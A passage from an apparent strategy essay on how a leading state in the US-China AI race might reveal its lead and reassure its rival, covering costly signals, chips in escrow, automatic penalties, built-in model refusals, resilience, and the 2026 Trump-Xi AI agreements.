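A state may also want to hide a lead. Suppose again that proof is free, but that the rival sabotages any state it knows to have a chance above 0.6, and that state then loses 0.25. The strongest states now stay silent along with the weakest, and only those between about 0.48 and 0.6 disclose. The rival estimates that silent states have an average chance of 0.48, but about 35 percent of them are above 0.6. The strongest states avoid sabotage by staying silent if that share is too small to make the rival sabotage every silent state.

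But hiding can cause the war of miscalculation that disclosure is supposed to prevent. If war costs each side 0.15, a silent state with a 0.65 chance of winning would get 0.5 by fighting, more than the 0.48 its rival offers. In this example, the threat of sabotage keeps the strongest states silent, and their silence leads the rival to offer them too little.

### Transparency and security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a similar trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). States could save money by agreeing to arm less, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other is complying. What it sees may also help it attack. Agreement is possible only if there is a level of openness that reassures one side without endangering the other. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the arms races between the great powers before the Second World War and between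 the superpowers during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

Iraq shows the problem. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons wanted to visit sites that also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States reportedly used information from the inspections to choose bombing targets in 1998. Iraq had weapons programs to hide in the early 1990s, but even a government with nothing to hide might have refused to show an enemy how its leader was guarded.

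Although the theory is about agreements to limit arms, the trade-off also applies to a state that only wants to prove how strong it is. Suppose a rival would believe a state's figure for total computing power only after seeing 60 percent of its large computing sites, but the state thinks it could survive an attack on no more than 40 percent of them. The state can't safely prove the figure by showing its sites. It might be able to if it first built enough spare capacity elsewhere to survive losing 60 percent. Protecting AI projects from attack could therefore make states more willing to be open about them.

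AI models are harder to show safely than most weapons. Inspecting a missile doesn't give a rival the missile, but anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model. A state can let a rival query the model without handing over the weights, but the rival then has less reason to believe that it is seeing the whole system.

In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is especially hard to monitor because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work in the same way. Nuclear facilities are easier to see and have relatively few other uses, so a state can open an enrichment plant to inspectors without exposing the rest of its economy. But to show that a large computing cluster is doing no military work, a state might have to reveal everything the cluster does, including its companies' commercial secrets.

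The cryptography findings show how defense and spying overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models to find weaknesses before attackers did, but the same ability could help an intelligence agency read a rival's messages. A Chinese inspector watching the tests could not tell which purpose they served, because the work would look the same for both.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members would enforce standards such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government customers or avoid losing access to valuable markets. If the standards worked, a state could show a rival its civilian systems without exposing its military ones, or reveal the size of its military program without opening every commercial data center. But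 a state that wanted to hide its strength could still run military work on civilian machines, so by counting the marked systems, its rival would again learn only the minimum size of the military program.

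## Whether a leading state can reveal its lead and still reassure its rival

A rival that believes a state's proof of its lead still has to decide whether to wait while that lead grows. Under Powell's condition, the rival may attack if the coming shift in power is large and sudden enough. A leading state that wants to be open therefore has to accompany its proof with either a limit on what it can do with its power or a reason to expect that it won't misuse that power.

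Patell and Guest examine what the United States could offer and call the strategy restraint. They propose it for the United States' own benefit, because a war with China would do the country enormous harm even if it won. The ability to dominate other countries may be worth giving up to avoid such a war. At some points in the Cold War, the United States likewise arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

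### A game about the leader's aims

In Patell and Guest's model, the leader has private information about its aims. It may be restrained or aggressive, and only an aggressive leader gains by dominating its rival. The leader first chooses a signal, such as a promise with a penalty for breaking it. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

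Suppose, with invented numbers, that war is worth −3 to each state, domination is worth −10 to the rival and 5 to an aggressive leader, and peace without domination is worth 0 to both. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the leader is aggressive, it attacks, even if the leader is actually restrained.

A restrained leading state cannot prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice, because an aggressive one has more to gain from being left alone. A restrained leader would give up as much as 3 to avoid war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 8, because peace saves it 3 and lets it gain another 5 later. It will therefore copy any sacrifice that a restrained leader is willing to make, and the rival learns nothing. The opposite is usually true of threats, because the state that cares more about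 a dispute will sacrifice more to show it.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties with any reassurance, and both apply here. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might mean little to a far stronger United States, and the leader's aims may change before it gains the advantage. In the example, even a rival that fully trusts today's leader will attack if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the leader will have turned aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. If the leader has a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total chance is 27 percent over three years and 34 percent over four, so trust is enough to prevent an attack when the advantage is three years away but not when it is four.

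### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest take their list of costly signals from the political scientist Kai Quek. The signals differ in when the leading state incurs a loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the leader pays | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
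| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making AI models obey such a rule |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | AI chips placed under another country's control |

Sunk costs and installment costs do little to reassure a rival. The leader bears them whether or not it later dominates, so they don't make domination less attractive, and an aggressive leader will accept them to gain time. Research on making models follow rules is an especially weak signal because AI companies want obedient models anyway.

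Tied hands can reassure the rival if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. In the example, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by dominating when the penalty is 5 or more, so the rival can safely wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces. With a penalty of 4, an aggressive leader still gains 1 by dominating, so it will make the same promise as a restrained leader and then break it.

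A leading state's promise not to use its advantage usually reveals nothing about its aims. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive leader is so afraid of being overtaken later that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Such a leader may refuse to accept a heavy penalty for breaking the promise, which reveals that it is aggressive. The rival then attacks, so identifying the aggressive leader does not prevent war.

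A large enough penalty for breaking a promise to a rival is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer outgrowing their rivals peacefully to ruling them by force, but Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would be enough.

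Congress could make a promise harder to break by requiring presidents to consult it before they use force, but the wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill that never became law covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might be over much sooner and involve no soldiers. A president might also carry it out as a covert action, and in extraordinary circumstances the law lets presidents limit notice of covert actions to eight members of Congress.

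Patell and Guest argue that a change in the leader's aims can also undermine tied-hands commitments. Their objection is stronger against promises that depend on the character of the people in office. A penalty that outweighs an aggressive leader's gain should also deter a leader who becomes aggressive later, unless that leader values dominance more than anyone expected.

### Chips in escrow and automatic penalties

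Reducible costs avoid some of these problems because the leader has already handed over something valuable. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its promise. If the United States got the assets back on a fixed date, it could attack after that. They therefore propose AI chips, which the United States could leave abroad indefinitely and keep using over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

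An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. A greater difficulty is that if AI made the American economy many times larger, a deposit that looked enormous today could become a tolerable loss. The deposit could grow with the economy, but a leader that had already become dominant could refuse to add to it. The chips would also lose value, since they go out of date within a few years.

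An automatic penalty would not need a host country. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centers if it detects that the United States has launched a first strike. They compare it to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. When Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, Russia and China denied that the sanctions were back in force, so even a penalty designed to be automatic can depend on other states' cooperation.

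A rival that could forge evidence of an American strike could also use the switch to shut down American data centers. Allowing officials to override the switch would protect against forgery and false alarms, but it would also let an aggressive government escape the penalty. The United States could also build new data centers without the switch.

### Removing the option to attack

A leading state would reassure its rival most completely by making domination impossible. Patell and Guest call measures that do this foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build AI that lacks certain abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has them but always refuses to use them against another country's sovereignty. A developer could write this refusal into its model specification, the document that describes how it wants a model to behave.

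A written rule of this kind could serve as a modest signal fairly soon. A guarantee is much harder to provide because developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. China would have to believe that nobody had removed the refusals and that the United States had no other powerful model. The absence of other models is the claim about AI that a state is least able to prove.

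Even a model that refused every military request could help scientists make a discovery that others turned into a weapon. It could also help build a successor without the same limits. The model could refuse to work on any successor that lacked them, but Patell and Guest warn that rules that pass unchanged from one generation of AI to the next could be dangerous. People need to be able to correct an AI system's goals that turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same technique to make bad rules permanent.

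The limits could apply to weapons instead of AI models. Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that they worked as described. They would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, since the leader could otherwise attack with its other weapons. The owner might also fake an attack to unlock its shields, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.

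A weapon that switches itself off outside a permitted area is easier to design, because it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But that missile also could not retaliate against the rival, which would weaken the deterrence that has helped keep the peace between nuclear states. Such a limit makes more sense for interceptors and other weapons that a state needs only near its own territory.

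### How disclosure makes reassurance harder

Most of these objections assume the worst case, in which the rival is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest point out that real governments may have several doubts about this at once, and moderate doubts can together keep a rival's confidence below the level at which it would attack.

Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get it. The chance that the United States gets one is then 35 percent. If China also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it to dominate, the overall chance of domination is 21 percent. With the payoffs in the earlier example, China attacks only if that chance is above 30 percent, so it stays at peace.

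The United States now proves that it has a very large lead. China raises its first estimate to 90 percent and its second to 95 percent, which puts the chance of domination at 51 percent. China attacks, although it has learned nothing about American intentions. To prevent the attack, the United States would have to persuade China that there was at most a 35 percent chance that the United States would use its advantage to dominate. Before the disclosure, China would have stayed at peace even if it had put that chance at 85 percent.

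A leader could try to reassure its rival before revealing its lead, but the reassurance can itself give the lead away. Patell and Guest suggest, for instance, that the Pentagon could promise to tell more members of Congress about secret weapons derived from AI, or revise its directive on autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that a rival might conclude from either step that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. They think the promise to Congress is worth that risk, because announcing it would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

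Both countries could accept limits more easily before either was sure of winning the race. The rival would need less reassurance then, and the leader would be giving up an advantage it might never get. But uncertainty about who will win also makes limits seem less urgent, and devices such as active shields don't exist yet.

The American government doesn't fully control what a rival learns. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as evidence of American state power. The Chinese government may read a company's announcement of a breakthrough the same way, even if the American government hasn't planned any reassurance to go with it.

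### Making an attack fail

A leader can also discourage an attack by making it more harmful to the attacker or less likely to succeed. In the example so far, an attack always stopped the leader. If an attack could fail, China would risk suffering the losses of war and still facing the danger. Even after the alarming disclosure, it would attack only if it thought the chance of success was above about 58 percent. A leader with well-protected data centers, and copies of its models in many places, could therefore reveal a large lead more safely than one that depended on a few exposed sites.

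In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They think an all-out race for an overwhelming first-mover advantage would itself endanger the country. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

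Frelinger and Mueller address their advice to the United States, but China could follow it too, and this might help more. If better defenses reduced China's loss under domination from 10 to 5, China would stay at peace in the example even if an attack were certain to succeed. American resilience alone would stop China from attacking without making it feel any safer, and an aggressive leading state could use that protection to finish its project undisturbed.

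*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes combining promises with resilience. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Unlike Patell and Guest's promise, which binds a leader that might abuse its power, this pledge also binds a state that is falling behind and might attack out of fear. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for the pledges to be enough, so the United States would also gather much better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its AI infrastructure by dispersing, hardening and hiding it.

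Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would suddenly gain control over the rest. Scientific discoveries will need testing, and factories will need time to make new products. If this is right, Powell's model also gives reason for optimism, because a gradual shift in power leaves time for concessions. That optimism would be misplaced if AI systems began improving each other so quickly that one country pulled away within months.

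Mazarr wants the United States to be transparent about its intentions but to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, and these aims partly conflict. Concealment makes an attack harder, but it also makes it harder for China to rule out a secret project. Spreading AI work over many known sites would also protect it, and would reduce openness less.

Mazarr prefers this plan to the threats of sabotage proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, partly because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack, so each side would watch the other with growing suspicion. Mazarr compares this unfavorably with the Cold War, when the certainty of retaliation deterred the superpowers and they did not rely on constant threats to strike first.

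A leader might avoid the problem by keeping its lead small. Patell and Guest mention a deliberate balance of AI power as an alternative to restraint, and special hardware that limits what chips can do as one way to maintain that balance. In the example, if China expected to keep up and put the chance of the United States gaining a decisive advantage at only 18 percent, it would not attack even if it were sure that the United States was hostile.

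To create a balance, the leader would have to slow down or help its rival, giving up much of what it is racing for. Blainey's argument also suggests that two nearly equal states may each expect to win a war. Openness would reduce that danger, and it looks safest under a balance because neither side would have a large lead to reveal.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

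The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries were meant to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents.

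Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

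An incident channel could prevent some wars of miscalculation. If a power failure stopped a Chinese training run, for example, Washington could quickly deny having caused it, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. Shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on what a test score means. Keeping humans involved in military decisions might prevent a flash war between automated systems. But their involvement would be hard to verify from outside, and it would not stop a leader from using a decisive advantage.

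These agreements are weak signals of restraint because an aggressive government would lose little by making them. Patell and Guest still see value in regular diplomacy. Repeated meetings give a rival new evidence about a government's aims, which matters if those aims can change. They also let the leading state find out whether its reassurances are working. The two countries would also need such meetings to negotiate anything stronger, such as an escrow of chips.

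The leaders did not resolve their harder disputes, over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American chip restrictions to test the improved relations. The United States has reasons to restrict chips that have nothing to do with dominating China, but China could easily take the restrictions as evidence that Washington wants to keep it behind. The restrictions also cost both countries far more than a promise to keep talking.
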